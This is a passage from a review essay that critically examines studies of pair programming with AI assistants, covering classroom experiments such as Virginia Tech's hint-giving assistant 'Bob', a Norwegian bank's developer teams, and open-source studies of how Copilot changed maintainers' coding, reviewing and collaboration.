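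The performance results seem to contradict those from William & Mary, where human pairs without AI had a higher median than students alone with AI. That difference was not significant, so there may be no real contradiction. If there is one, better AI can't explain the Java students' success, because half the study used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model than those available at William & Mary. Preparation could explain it. Smith (2026) notes in *Pair Programming with AI*, a review of research on students who pair with AI, that Fan and colleagues gave their students guidance on good practice for the model they used. The Java students also stayed with one kind of partner, whereas Lyu and colleagues' students changed arrangements from one assignment to the next and had little time to get good at any of them.

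Fan and colleagues found no significant difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, although Claude 3 Opus was a much stronger model. Different students used them in different years, so differences between the students could have hidden a difference between the models. Both models may also have been good enough for the exercises. If so, a better model would change little in such a course until it changed what students do, as coding agents have.

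They also report that how useful students found the assistant accounted for part of its effect on motivation and the other outcomes. Students may get more out of a tool they believe in, or students who are doing well may think better of the tool that helped them.

Smith reviewed ten studies with 532 participants in total and concluded that students with AI partners often do better on tasks but feel less socially connected. Fan and colleagues supplied 44% of those participants, so the review is only partly independent confirmation of their results. Smith also misreports the William & Mary course, saying that students paired with an AI scored highest. Pairs of students working together with AI tools scored highest, and students whose only partner was an AI scored lowest, so a teacher who relied on the review could conclude the opposite of what the data support.

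### Help received or skill learned

An assignment score doesn't show how much of the work was the student's and how much was the assistant's. Two students might both get 60 for a page that sorts a list of products, even if one could write the sorting code again the next day and the other just accepted the assistant's suggestion. Working with a classmate has the same problem, since a student who let their partner do everything also gets the 60.

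Lyu and colleagues could have learned more from the course's in-person final exam, but they used it to repeat their survey of what students thought about pairing and AI, and nobody had to program without help. A single exam score would not have been enough, because every student had worked in all three arrangements and the score could not be credited to any one of them. The researchers would have needed separate questions on the topic of each assignment, to compare students who had worked on a topic in a human pair with students who had worked on it alone with AI. Gardella and colleagues avoided this problem with their retest.

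Each class in the Java course kept one kind of partner, which makes it easier to test fairly how students perform unaided. However, Fan and colleagues describe the AI-assisted groups as doing better in programming tasks, and do not describe them as doing better without the assistant. The better performance could also reflect the assistant's help.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies with 1,069 participants that compared the exam results of students who learned programming with and without AI. In the three studies that allowed AI during the exam, students who had learned with it scored 0.76 standard deviations higher (measured as Hedges' g, which is d with a correction for small samples). In the seven that did not, the difference was −0.06, with a confidence interval from −0.36 to 0.24,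 so learning with AI could have done modest harm, modest good or nothing.

The comparison is between studies, and three courses are few, so something else about them could have raised the scores. Still, we would expect this pattern if AI mostly improves the work students hand in and changes what they know very little. The average may also combine gains in some courses with losses in others, because the results varied much more than chance would explain. Experiments that teach people a new programming library and then take the assistant away can test the effect on learning more directly.

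Scores will be an even poorer guide with current tools. Students working alone with AI had a median score of 33.33, so the assistants of late 2024 left much of the work undone. A coding agent could now probably finish most assignments of this size before the end of class, and a student's score would then hardly depend on whether they had worked with a classmate or understood the code.

The students at William & Mary seem to have distinguished good output from learning. During the semester, they came to agree more strongly that AI tools are very good at programming, but their view of whether the tools helped them develop their own skills barely changed. In the second half of the semester, more of them agreed that the tools would help them develop those skills only with guidance, for example from an instructor.

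## Two people sharing one AI assistant

A student at William & Mary complained that AI drew each partner into a separate conversation. One remedy is to give the pair a single assistant, so that both partners see every question and answer. Daryanto, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this at Virginia Tech in *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming*, comparing pairs who shared an assistant, pairs in which each student had their own, and students working alone with an assistant. Students copied much less AI code when they had a human partner, and it made no difference whether the pair shared the assistant. But students who shared one found it less disruptive and felt more responsible for understanding its suggestions.

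### An assistant that gives hints

Twenty computer science students took part in ten pairs, and the partners in each pair already knew each other. Each session lasted 90 minutes and took place over Zoom. Every student tried all three arrangements, in varying order, with a new puzzle and 17 minutes for each. In one puzzle, a customer wants to use up a gift card on exactly two items. Students had to write a function that takes one item and finds another that costs exactly the remaining balance, then find every such pair, then pick the pair containing the most expensive item. The other two puzzles, about step counts and meeting rooms, also had three sub-tasks.

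Partners worked in a shared online editor and could talk to each other. The researchers asked them to let only one person type at a time, so each pair had a driver and a navigator.

The assistant, Bob, ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and the researchers had instructed it to teach. It answered students' questions with hints of 10 to 30 words. When a student typed a comment describing what the code should do, Bob replied with a list of steps, and the student could right-click a step to see its code. Students could also ask Bob to check a block of code, and Bob commented on the result whenever they ran the program.

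Bob also interrupted with a hint if nobody typed or spoke for five seconds, though at most once every 20 seconds. It could interrupt up to about 50 times in a 17-minute task. A shared Bob addressed both partners, while with personal assistants each partner had a Bob that the other didn't see.

### Less copying, about the same progress

Daryanto and colleagues counted a line of code as AI-written if a student had pasted or retyped the whole line from a suggestion. They counted a suggestion as used if students put it into the code, discussed it with their partner or asked Bob a follow-up question.

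| | One student with an assistant | Two students, shared assistant | Two students, one assistant each |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written code (95% confidence interval) | 23.1% (4.4 to 66.5) | 1.4% (0.2 to 9.5) | 1.2% (0.2 to 8.9) |
| Suggestions used | 83.1% | 67.2% | 45.0% |
| Felt responsible for understanding suggestions (1 to 7) | 2.80 | 6.05 | 2.60 |
| Found the AI too disruptive (1 to 7) | 6.01 | 2.71 | 6.18 |
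| Collaborative learning (average rating) | 4.63 | 5.56 | 5.18 |
| Sub-tasks completed, out of 3 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The interval for students alone is so wide that a typical student might have copied almost nothing or most of the program. The drop from 23.1% is still statistically significant because the analysis compares each student with themselves across all three arrangements. The test probably overstates the certainty, though, because it counts lines, and a student who pastes a ten-line function makes only one decision.

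The share of suggestions used measures attention more than dependence. A pair that argues about a hint for two minutes and then rejects it has used it by this definition, while a navigator who silently considers a private hint and ignores it has not. This may partly explain why personal assistants have the lowest share.

Pairs sharing Bob and students working alone did not differ significantly in the number of sub-tasks they completed, but the estimate is imprecise. Under the researchers' model, a pair may have completed from less than half as many sub-tasks as a student working alone to almost 80% more. In 17 minutes, two students working separately finished 3.4 sub-tasks between them, while a pair sharing Bob finished 1.5. That is a large loss of output if the aim is finished code, but perhaps a reasonable one if the aim is learning.

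Students said they learned more collaboratively with a human partner. Some of the difference comes from the questionnaire's wording, since someone working alone with Bob can hardly agree with statements such as "I was able to develop problem-solving skills through peer collaboration."

### Does being watched explain the drop?

Daryanto and colleagues attribute the drop in AI-written code to accountability. In their account, students whose partner can see their prompts feel answerable for them, so they try to understand the suggestions first and copy less. In the interviews, one student said that with someone watching the prompts, "I need to be more mature and try to understand the code first." Another felt "a little bit of pressure" not to look dependent on AI.

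That doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because a partner sees the prompts only when the assistant is shared, and sharing made no difference to how much students copied. Students who shared an assistant felt more responsible than those with personal assistants (a rating of 6.05 against 2.60). But students with personal assistants felt no more responsible than students working alone (2.60 against 2.80), and their share of AI-written code fell just as far as in the shared group. Daryanto and colleagues write in their abstract that the effect was strongest with the shared assistant, but the figures for AI-written code don't support that.

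Students rated their agreement with a single survey statement: "I felt responsible for understanding the AI's suggestions before applying them." The statement doesn't mention a partner or being watched, so a high rating doesn't show where the feeling came from. A student who had a personal assistant and copied nothing might also have disagreed simply because the statement didn't apply. That can't fully explain the ratings, since students with a shared assistant copied just as little and agreed strongly.

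The responsibility ratings also fall as the disruptiveness ratings rise, and in each arrangement the two add up to about 8.8. Perhaps people feel little duty toward an assistant that keeps interrupting them. Or perhaps both questions mostly measured whether students liked working with Bob, in which case the 6.05 is weaker evidence about accountability than the researchers suppose.

There are more ordinary reasons for a pair to copy less. One partner may know how to write the loop, so nobody needs Bob's version. And under the rule that only one person types, a navigator with a personal assistant could get its code into the program only through the driver or by taking over the typing.

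A weaker form of the accountability explanation is still possible. Even with personal assistants, both partners share an editor, so pasted code appears on both screens. Students may have avoided pasting because it would look bad, without feeling any particular duty to understand what they read. To test this, researchers would need to pair students with someone who watches but doesn't help.

Almog ran similar experiments, though not with programmers. For *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025), he hired 450 freelancers to sort images into categories with the help of AI recommendations, and told them that an evaluator's feedback would help decide who got better-paid work afterwards. When the evaluator could see only their accuracy, workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases. When the evaluator could also see how often they switched, the rate fell to 26.2% and their accuracy fell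 from 79.1% to 76.4%. These workers also spent about two seconds longer on their own first answers, but those answers were no better, and they didn't get better at choosing which recommendations to follow.

Being watched made people use AI less without making them more careful. The watched workers rejected more advice that was right, which is under-reliance. An evaluator who can award money is a harsher audience than a friend on Zoom, but in a companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), people disregarded AI advice and did worse even when nothing depended on what others thought of them. Daryanto and colleagues didn't record whether the suggestions students ignored were right, so we can't tell whether the pairs avoided errors or only used Bob less.

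### Pairs that talk and pairs that don't

Conversation may explain more than supervision does. Pairs averaged 144 utterances per session with the shared assistant and 134 with personal ones, against 36 for students working alone. Students working alone mostly thought aloud or asked Bob for information, often about what to do next. Pairs also agreed, objected and gave reasons. In total, the ten pairs made 77 utterances justifying a proposal when they shared an assistant and 35 when they used personal ones, while students working alone made none. A typical one was "That avoids recomputing values, so it's more efficient."

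The zero is expected, since a student working alone has nobody to persuade. The gap between 77 and 35 is perhaps the best argument for sharing an assistant. Partners who have read the same hint can argue about it, but with personal assistants, one student said, a partner "could be referencing something that I don't see." However, a few talkative pairs could produce such a gap, and the researchers tested for differences across all three arrangements, not between these two specifically. They also labeled only about a third of the utterances by hand and used a language model for the rest. The model matched the human labels 83% to 91% of the time.

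One pair of master's students hardly talked to each other, and 56% of their final code came from the AI. One of them said they were so used to AI that "it just came out of habit." Daryanto and colleagues conclude that a partner's presence does little when the two don't communicate. That is plausible, but relying on the assistant could also have reduced the talking, because two people who let an assistant write the program have little left to discuss.

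The very low percentages in the table, 1.4% and 1.2%, are a statistical model's estimates for a typical pair, so one extreme pair like this has little influence on them. A plain average would be higher. If one pair in ten has 56% AI-written code, the average over the ten is at least 5.6%, even if the others copied nothing. A teacher with 30 pairs should expect a few like this one.

Silence is common in student teams even without AI. In *The Help Ladder*, Keelawat, Narlapati and colleagues (2026) watched ten teams of three write a small game without AI coding assistants. Every team split up the functions early on, and students who got stuck tended to keep struggling alone, partly because they didn't want to interrupt. The researchers then built a tool that detected when someone seemed stuck and suggested that a teammate help. Teammates often ignored the suggestions because working out what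 was wrong with someone else's code took too long.

A later version used AI to break the problem into steps, starting with something easy such as a typo, and pointed the helper to the exact place. In a test with 12 students, teammates helped each other more often and finished more tasks than they did in an editor without these prompts. Unlike Bob, this AI gets people to help each other, which might have suited the silent pair better.

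### Assistants that interrupt

Students found Bob far less disruptive when they shared it, probably in part because of the five-second rule. Two people who are talking keep a shared assistant quiet, whereas someone working alone is mostly silent and keeps getting hints. Students also complained that personal assistants pulled the partners in different directions. Nearly everyone turned off Bob's voice because it kept talking over them until it finished its sentence.

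Students working alone with the AI assistant Bob rated its disruptiveness 6.01 out of 7 but still used 83.1% of its suggestions. This suggests that people may rely on an assistant even when they find it disruptive.

A pause in typing is a poor sign that a programmer needs help. In *Assistance or Disruption* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025), 18 students programmed alone with an assistant that sometimes acted without being asked. Students said that when they stopped typing for a while, they were usually thinking. They rated the disruption at 1.56 out of 7 when the assistant only answered requests and 4.61 when it acted on its own. The rating was 3.78 when a visible cursor and status messages showed what the assistant was doing, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

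People are more receptive to help when they have just finished something. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) followed 15 professional developers through five days of ordinary work. Developers took up 52% of the offers of help that appeared right after they had saved a finished set of changes to the project's history. When the offer came after they had rejected an AI edit, they took up 31% and dismissed 62%. One developer compared those offers to advertising. Badly timed offers may waste a lot of time, since *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug. At that rate, people working on a 17-minute puzzle would have had time to recover from at most one of Bob's hints.

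In both studies, people spent about half as long on each suggestion when the assistant offered it unasked (45 seconds instead of 101 for Kuo and colleagues' developers). Kuo and colleagues take this as a sign that the suggestions fit what people were doing, but it could equally mean that people checked them less. Only 27% of the developers called the suggestions reliable, and several of Pu and colleagues' students said they understood less of their code when the assistant took the initiative. Initiative may also affect accountability. In the workplace experiment *The New Social Image* (2026), people felt more accountable when the AI took less initiative, but only when the AI was highly competent. Bob was a weak model, so the effect might be larger with a current one.

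Unrequested help can also work well for a human pair. In *ProPACT*, Golrang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had 26 pairs fix bugs with and without a system that tracked their eyes. The system used their gaze to estimate whether the partners were looking at the same code, and their pupils to estimate how hard each was working. It also tried to predict trouble 30 seconds ahead. It could then highlight what the other partner was looking at, suggest that the two talk, or switch on Copilot's completions for a while. As a last resort, it gave a hint about the bug.

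Golrang and colleagues report that pairs fixed more bugs in less time with the system than without it. Their comparison includes human pairs with no AI help, which Daryanto and colleagues left out, but we can't tell from it whether the pairs worked together better or just benefited from the hints and completions. Partners' attention was also better aligned in the two minutes after the system stepped in than in the two minutes before. But the system steps in when alignment is about to be poor, and poor alignment tends to be temporary, so it might have improved anyway.

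### Private assistants over a month

Partners on a longer project often work in different places and use AI privately, so they are more like the students with personal assistants. In *Students' Perception Accuracy of Partners' AI Use*, which cites the Virginia Tech experiment, Graf, Beinstingel and colleagues (2026) studied 103 student pairs who spent a month writing a computer game at a large European university. On three occasions, each student estimated how much of their own and their partner's programming involved AI. The researchers used these estimates to work out whether partners agreed about who relied on AI more.

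At the start, 24% of the pairs disagreed substantially, and 14% still did near the end. A quarter of the pairs agreed less at the end than at the start, although they had met in person to program together. When students guessed which tasks their partner used AI for, they mostly described their own habits. They also underestimated how often their partner had AI write a whole feature.

Pairs who disagreed more at the start got somewhat lower project grades (a correlation of −0.20), mainly when the partners had done poorly on an earlier programming test. The study was observational, and Graf and colleagues warn against reading it causally. For example, two people who barely talk will misjudge each other and will probably also write a worse game, however they use AI. The average grade was 95.9, so there was also little room for grades to differ. Still, the result suggests an easy experiment in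 which partners can see each other's prompt histories. Graf and colleagues propose this and say nobody knows yet whether it would help.

### How far the Virginia Tech results carry over

Friends solving short puzzles in one sitting are an easy case for collaboration. Yet within 90 minutes, the odds that a line was AI-written nearly doubled with each successive task, and students felt less responsible for understanding the AI's suggestions. Daryanto and colleagues suspect that students grew used to the tool and got tired. Whatever the cause, a partner's influence might not last a semester.

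There was also no human pair without AI, so we can't tell whether Bob helped or hindered the pairs. The William & Mary course didn't settle this either.

Unlike Bob, which gave hints, current coding agents write whole programs. In the real sessions analyzed in *SWE-chat* (2026), agents wrote an average of 55.3% of the lines that people saved to their projects, and wrote nearly all of them in 41.1% of sessions. Two people sharing such an agent would have few chances to reject individual lines and would mostly discuss finished code. Those discussions might still be valuable. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), students who worked alone with agents were productive but understood their code poorly, and a partner could at least ask what the code does.

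Daryanto and colleagues also did not test what students had learned. The pairs copied less and explained more, which should help them learn unless one partner did all the thinking. A retest like the one Gardella and colleagues ran would show how often that happened.

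## Pairing and collaboration in professional teams and open-source projects

Unlike the Virginia Tech students, who paired because researchers asked them to, most teams at Sparebank1 Utvikling, a Norwegian financial software company with about 600 employees, were already pairing when AI tools arrived. *Generative AI and Developer Workflows* (Stray, Moe and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 days of observing two of these teams between May 2023 and February 2024. The developers used AI in 30 of 33 pair sessions, but less than when they worked alone, and they usually turned to it last.

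### Asking the partner first

Stray and colleagues studied two teams with 28 members, 15 of them developers, and interviewed 14 people. The developers used ChatGPT and Copilot, the latter mainly for inline completion. They used AI in all 16 solo sessions that the researchers observed. They estimated that it saved them 23 minutes a day on average, and some said it made them calmer. Half of the interviewees named wrong answers as the main drawback, and four named interruptions.

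When a pair got stuck, the partners asked each other first, then searched the company's Slack channels, then tried Google and Stack Overflow, and opened ChatGPT only if all of that had failed. Developers working alone had nearly stopped using Google because ChatGPT was quicker, so it is odd that pairs tried Google before ChatGPT. Embarrassment may partly explain this. In May 2023, developers seemed uncomfortable when the researchers asked about ChatGPT, though by January they were more open about it. Almog's freelancers also followed AI advice less often when an evaluator could see how often they did.

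Interviewees disagreed about whether AI disturbed their pairing. One said they paid less attention to Copilot's suggestions when they had a partner, and another called AI "a bit of a disturbing element". A third, an experienced developer, said AI made them code faster and didn't disturb them at all. Stray and colleagues give no figure for how much less pairs used AI, and a session seems to have counted as AI use even if the pair used a tool only once.

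Junior developers benefited most clearly from a human partner. Less experienced developers often accepted code that would not compile or that used the wrong variables, and one of them lost time trying to repair such a function. In pairs that included a less experienced developer, the partners took time to discuss Copilot's suggestions, and an experienced driver decided for both whether to use them. Pairing this way provides a check on over-reliance without either person having to remember to make it. But the researchers saw this in only a few sessions and did not count errors.

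Developers also divided their questions between people and tools. One developer, worried about HTML injection, an attack in which someone types code into a web form, asked ChatGPT about it and then asked a colleague whether the company already had a safe input field. Five interviewees said they went to a colleague first with questions about the company's own systems. Six said they considered whether colleagues had time before asking them. One of these developers found it "easy to over-rely on AI since it's always available", while constantly bothering teammates would be annoying. So developers may rely on an assistant out of politeness to colleagues, regardless of how good they think its answers are.

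### What the rest of the team gets

Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, has promoted pairing for years. In *Coding assistants do not replace pair programming*, Thoughtworks engineer Böckeler (2023) objects to GitHub's slogan "your AI pair programmer" because it treats pairing as help for one person. She agrees that assistants can get someone unstuck, explain a technology and speed up routine work, but argues that pairing also improves the team and that an assistant covers only a small part of what pairing offers.

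Pairing reduces the number of unfinished changes a team has under way, from six to three for a team of six developers, so fewer of them conflict. A second person has already read each change, so the team can merge it the same day without waiting for a reviewer. When one partner is away, nobody has to relearn the work from notes. Giving each of the six developers an AI assistant instead may speed up every change, but the team still has six changes under way, and only one person understands each.

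Pairing also spreads knowledge that nobody has written down. Suppose the team that wrote the bill-splitting function first let the restaurant absorb the leftover cent, and the accounting department complained. The code now charges the cent to the first guest, but the reason isn't recorded there. A colleague who remembers the complaint can mention it when a newcomer is about to change the rule, but a language model can do so only if someone has recorded the complaint where the model can read it.

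Böckeler therefore recommends using assistants within a human pair, and argues that this is also the best protection against the assistants' mistakes. The Virginia Tech experiment gives her some support, since students with a human partner copied far less AI code. Thoughtworks' *Replacing pair programming with AI* (2024), an entry in its regular guide to techniques and tools, also advises against replacing pairing completely. The entry was labelled "Hold" in October 2024 and April 2025. It is not in the current edition, and Thoughtworks warns that older entries may no longer be relevant.

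Neither text includes measurements, and both come from a company with a long commitment to pairing. Changes since 2023 have also weakened one part of the argument and may have strengthened another. Coding agents can now answer many questions about the code that used to need a colleague. But a developer who runs several agents at once may have more unfinished changes open than anyone did in 2023, which is the problem pairing was supposed to reduce.

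### Developers who would rather not pair

Pairing takes more person-hours than working alone, and it has practical problems that an AI partner might ease. One, according to Ma and colleagues, is finding tasks that are neither too simple nor unsuitable for two people. Many developers also don't want to pair, and even Thoughtworks concedes that some "can't stand it".

These developers would work alone without an assistant, so whether a human partner is better doesn't matter for them. An assistant that catches one error in five is a poor navigator, but it catches more errors than no navigator at all.

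Some participants in *Two's a Crowd* (2026), a study of developers with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), were more comfortable pairing with an AI assistant than with a person. One admitted to "probably" having more positive feelings about pairing with an AI than with a human. Those who liked AI tools said the tools let them concentrate for long stretches without interruption. The tools also kept asking for clarification and summarizing the work, which made developers put their plans into words. If pairing is valuable because developers have to explain their thinking, an assistant that asks questions can apparently provide some of that value.

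The same developers described losing a second person to check the code. One said, "if it doesn't work it's all on me." When two people each had an AI tool and one handed work to an agent without saying so, the other could also find it hard to follow what was going on, much as the William & Mary students did when their partner was busy in a private chat.

Personality probably matters as well. *Human-AI Programming Role Optimization* (Valovy, 2025), a doctoral thesis with 200 experimental participants, reports that professionals were 23% more motivated on average when their programming role suited their personality. Requiring everyone to pair all day will therefore suit some people badly.

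A developer's dislike of pairing is little evidence of how much the team would gain from it. The developer who works alone with an assistant enjoys the quiet, while the colleague who takes over the code next year has a harder job. The case for AI partners is strong for people who would never have paired, but weaker for a company that uses assistants as a reason to stop pairing. Stray and colleagues saw no sign of teams giving up pairing at Sparebank1 Utvikling, where two-thirds of the sessions they observed were pair sessions, but they didn't know how much the teams had paired before.

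### Free Copilot for some maintainers

Open-source projects publish their code for anyone to read, change and reuse. Their maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, often live in different countries and rarely pair. They collaborate in writing on GitHub, where users report problems as "issues" and contributors propose changes as "pull requests". GitHub records all of this, so researchers can count collaboration there in ways they can't in an office.

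*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) used these records to estimate how Copilot changed what maintainers do. Comparing users with non-users would mislead, because people who choose Copilot may differ in other ways. But when Copilot went on general sale in June 2022 for $10 a month, GitHub gave it free to the maintainers of leading projects, which it ranked using a secret formula and cutoff. Maintainers could only find out whether they qualified by applying.

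In GitHub's *Inside the research*, an interview conducted by one of their co-authors, Hoffmann and Boysel explain why the cutoff helps to measure Copilot's effect. If a million projects were ranked and the cutoff were at 500,000, the top and bottom projects would have little in common, but numbers 499,999 and 500,001 would be nearly the same, and luck would decide which of them got free Copilot. Any difference that appears at the cutoff should therefore come from the free access. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. The study followed 187,489 developers, but the main comparison uses only the 5,500 or so within 100 places of the cutoff, over one year.

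Among maintainers who narrowly qualified, coding's share of activity rose by 5.4 percentage points from a base of 43.4%, and project management's share fell by 10 points from a base of 40.2%. In relative terms, coding rose by 12% and project management fell by 25%. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2025), a brief about the paper, understates these changes by giving them as 5.4% and 10%.

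"Project management" here includes opening, sorting and assigning issues and reviewing other people's pull requests. Most of this work involves contact with other people. In this category, eligible maintainers closed more issues but requested fewer reviews, did fewer reviews and assigned fewer issues. In coding, they uploaded more changes directly and sent slightly fewer pull requests, so less of their code went through a step where others are asked to review it.

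Hoffmann and colleagues found that maintainers with free access to an AI pair programmer dealt with 79.3% fewer people in public projects, a drop of 17 from an average of about 22. This figure counts different people, so it doesn't measure how often they talked. After adjusting for maintainers' experience and popularity, the fall was 49.1%. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and employment, gives only the larger figure.

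Hoffmann and colleagues interpret the fall as a move from large projects to smaller ones, and they also found that eligible maintainers got involved in about 15 more new projects. Two different changes can lower the count: maintainers may work on small projects of their own, where they meet fewer people, or they may stop answering newcomers' questions.

### An effect too large for its cause

The sizes of these effects are hard to believe. Free access led few additional maintainers to use Copilot. About 16% of those just inside the cutoff used it at least once during the year, against about 10% just outside. If only the users changed their behavior, that 16% would have to account for the entire 10-point fall in project management. They would have had to cut its share by about 62 points on average, but the average maintainer's share was only about 40%. Each user would also have had to drop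 more than 100 collaborators, from an average of 22.

Copilot could have affected maintainers who never used it, for example if a colleague who used it stopped sending them questions. But that effect would have to be almost as large as the effect on users, so it seems more likely that the maintainers on the two sides of the cutoff differed in some way besides Copilot. Hoffmann and colleagues found no differences in account age, followers or the other traits they checked, but they couldn't check everything.

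Hoffmann and colleagues also compared how eligible and ineligible maintainers changed from the year before general release to the year after, which removes any gap that already existed between the groups. In this comparison, coding's share rose by only 0.4 points and project management's fell by 1.1. They present this as confirmation, and it does confirm the direction, but the effects are about a tenth as large. The shares are running totals, which change slowly, so the comparison may understate a real shift. Spread over the extra users, a 1.1-point fall would still be a substantial change for each of them, but a possible one.

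This second comparison doesn't cover the number of collaborators, so the 79.3% and 49.1% figures rely on the cutoff alone. The public data also miss much of what maintainers do. About 45% of Copilot use came in weeks when the maintainer did nothing visible in public projects, and maintainers may talk to each other in private projects or by email. The evidence suggests that maintainers with Copilot spend somewhat more time coding and somewhat less dealing with other people, but it doesn't show that four-fifths of their collaboration disappeared.

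### More code for experienced people to review

Hoffmann and colleagues asked what happens when maintainers get an AI assistant, but most of the code that maintainers review comes from other people, who can get one too. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,755 Microsoft-owned open-source projects from July 2020 to July 2022, a period that includes the first year of Copilot's preview. The preview supported five languages, including Python and JavaScript. The Tilburg University team compared projects in these languages with projects in seven others, such as Java and C++, before and after the preview launched.

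Projects in the supported languages gained 17.7% more added lines of code and 4.3% more pull requests, relative to the others. They also needed 2.4% more rework, meaning changes that contributors made to a pull request after submitting it. The rework gap grew during the year and was between 4% and 10% in the last four months.

Xu and colleagues then looked at 1,699 individual contributors, sorted by how many commits (saved sets of changes) they had made before the launch.

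| Change after Copilot's launch | Least active quarter | Most active quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +43.5% | −19% |
| Pull requests | +17.7% | No significant change |
| Pull requests reviewed | No significant change | +6.5% (p = 0.086) |

Xu and colleagues conclude that less experienced people produced more code with AI and that experts had to stop writing their own code to review and repair this work. This is plausible, and the cURL project, which makes a widely used data transfer tool, is a severe example. They say that cURL stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026 because AI-generated reports were taking up reviewers' time without finding anything useful.

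Xu and colleagues estimate that each core contributor (someone in the most active quarter) reviewed about 10 more pull requests a year and made 164 fewer commits. The extra reviewing could account for the drop in commits only if one review took as long as about 16 commits, so the figures support that explanation less well than the paper's title suggests.

Ordinary ups and downs in activity may explain some of the 19% fall among the most active quarter of contributors and the 43.5% rise among the least active. A person who made 1,000 commits last year because of a big launch will probably make fewer this year, and a person who was barely active has more room to go up than down. We would therefore expect the first group to decline and the second to rise even without Copilot. Comparing each group with equally active people in the other programming languages would remove this effect, but the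 equation that Xu and colleagues publish has no term for how the busiest contributors in those languages changed.

The rise in reviews is harder to explain that way, since people who become less active would usually review less too. But the rise is small and just misses the usual standard of statistical significance. There is stronger statistical evidence that busy contributors reviewed code in about 5% more projects.

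Xu and colleagues grouped contributors by activity, so the least active quarter, whom they call less experienced, would include a senior engineer who rarely works on a project. They also couldn't see who used Copilot, and they say the preview mostly reached Microsoft and GitHub employees and some well-known maintainers.

The study treats rework as a sign of technical debt, the extra work that today's shortcuts cause later. But rework happens before the code becomes part of the project, and a reviewer who sends back a careless change and gets a better one has prevented some debt. The 2.4% figure mainly shows that reviewing took slightly more work.

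The two studies could both be right, even though maintainers in one coded more and reviewed less while core contributors in the other did the opposite. A maintainer who gets an assistant can write code faster, but when everyone else gets one, the maintainer has more code to review. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (2024) is consistent with this. By Xu and colleagues' summary, projects that adopted Copilot got more code but needed more time to coordinate merging it. An assistant can therefore reduce the time an individual spends on collaboration while increasing the total for the project.

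All of this concerns early versions of Copilot, which completed code inline, so contributors still had to understand a project well enough to place the suggested lines. A coding agent can now prepare an entire pull request for someone who has never read the project, so the amount of code sent to maintainers has probably grown more than their capacity to review it. Researchers have begun to measure how code review changes once teams adopt agents.

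### Interruptions avoided or lessons missed

Suppose developers do talk to fewer people once they have an assistant. Whether that is good depends on which conversations they stopped having.

The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy takes a favorable view of AI assistants. Maintainers of popular projects get too many requests and have too little time for coding, which they prefer. If users and contributors can get their answers from an assistant, maintainers are interrupted less and nobody is worse off. One developer at Sparebank1 Utvikling asked Copilot for the default value of a Boolean variable in Go, a question to which a colleague could probably have added nothing.

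The developer with the HTML injection question knew to ask a colleague whether the company already had a safe input field. A newcomer might not, and might follow ChatGPT's general advice and build a new one. If the newcomer had asked a colleague the general question instead, the colleague would probably have mentioned the existing field. People often learn the most useful things about a project from answers to some other question. In the Saarland experiment, human pairs strayed from the code in this way far more often than Copilot users did.

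When a beginner asks an AI assistant instead of a colleague, the colleague also misses a chance to learn what the documentation fails to explain. In open-source projects, much of this teaching happens in code review. Xu and colleagues worry that contributors who get quick solutions from AI learn less from contributing. A contributor can now paste a reviewer's comment into an assistant and send back the corrected code without understanding either. The reviewer has then done the work of a mentor, but the project has not gained someone who can review future changes.

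Hoffmann and colleagues' results hint that newer people withdraw the most. Project management's share of activity fell by 16 points among maintainers with newer GitHub accounts and by 6.7 among those with older accounts. These figures come from the cutoff comparison, so their sizes are doubtful, and a new account can belong to a veteran. Hoffmann and colleagues see a benefit for less able developers, who get to code more, but the shift may be a loss if these maintainers also have the most to learn from others.

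Counting collaborators can't settle this, because a pointless interruption and a useful lesson each count as one contact. Three other kinds of data could.

The most direct way to test whether AI assistants remove only needless interruptions is to look at the questions developers ask each other. GitHub issues are public, so researchers could sort the questions there into those that any good reference book answers and those that need knowledge of the particular project. If assistants remove only needless interruptions, the first kind should become rarer and the second should stay about as common. At a company, researchers would also need colleagues' messages, since most questions there never reach a public page.

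Rework could show whether contributors learn from review, since those who do should need fewer corrections on their tenth pull request than on their first. Xu and colleagues' measure could test this if researchers followed the same people over time and compared those who started before AI tools became common with those who started after. A smaller drop in corrections among the later group would suggest that contributors were no longer learning from review. However, better tools would also cause a smaller drop, because contributors who use them will make fewer mistakes from the start.

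The third is what happens when someone leaves. Researchers could count how many people have changed or reviewed each part of a project, then measure how long repairs take after that part's main author stops contributing. If assistants reduce shared knowledge in teams, fewer people should know each part and repairs should take longer, at least where agents can't work out the fix from the code. Researchers could also check how many newcomers later become reviewers. GitHub's records cover people who made their first contribution in 2022, some of whom should be maintainers by now.

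## Learning a new programming library with and without an AI assistant

GitHub's records may show whether newcomers become reviewers, but not whether an AI assistant kept anyone from learning. To find that out, researchers have to teach people something new, with and without an assistant, and then test everyone without it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 programmers and Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Programmers with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz straight afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one, and were not significantly faster at the task. Both researchers did the work through Anthropic, which sells coding assistants and had no commercial reason to hope for this result.

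### Two exercises and a quiz

Trio is a library for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something slow. A program that fetches 100 web pages one after another, at a second each, takes 100 seconds. If it sends all the requests at once, it takes little more than one second. In Trio, the programmer starts tasks inside a "nursery", a block of code that ends only when every task in it has ended, and writes "await" before any step that may take time.

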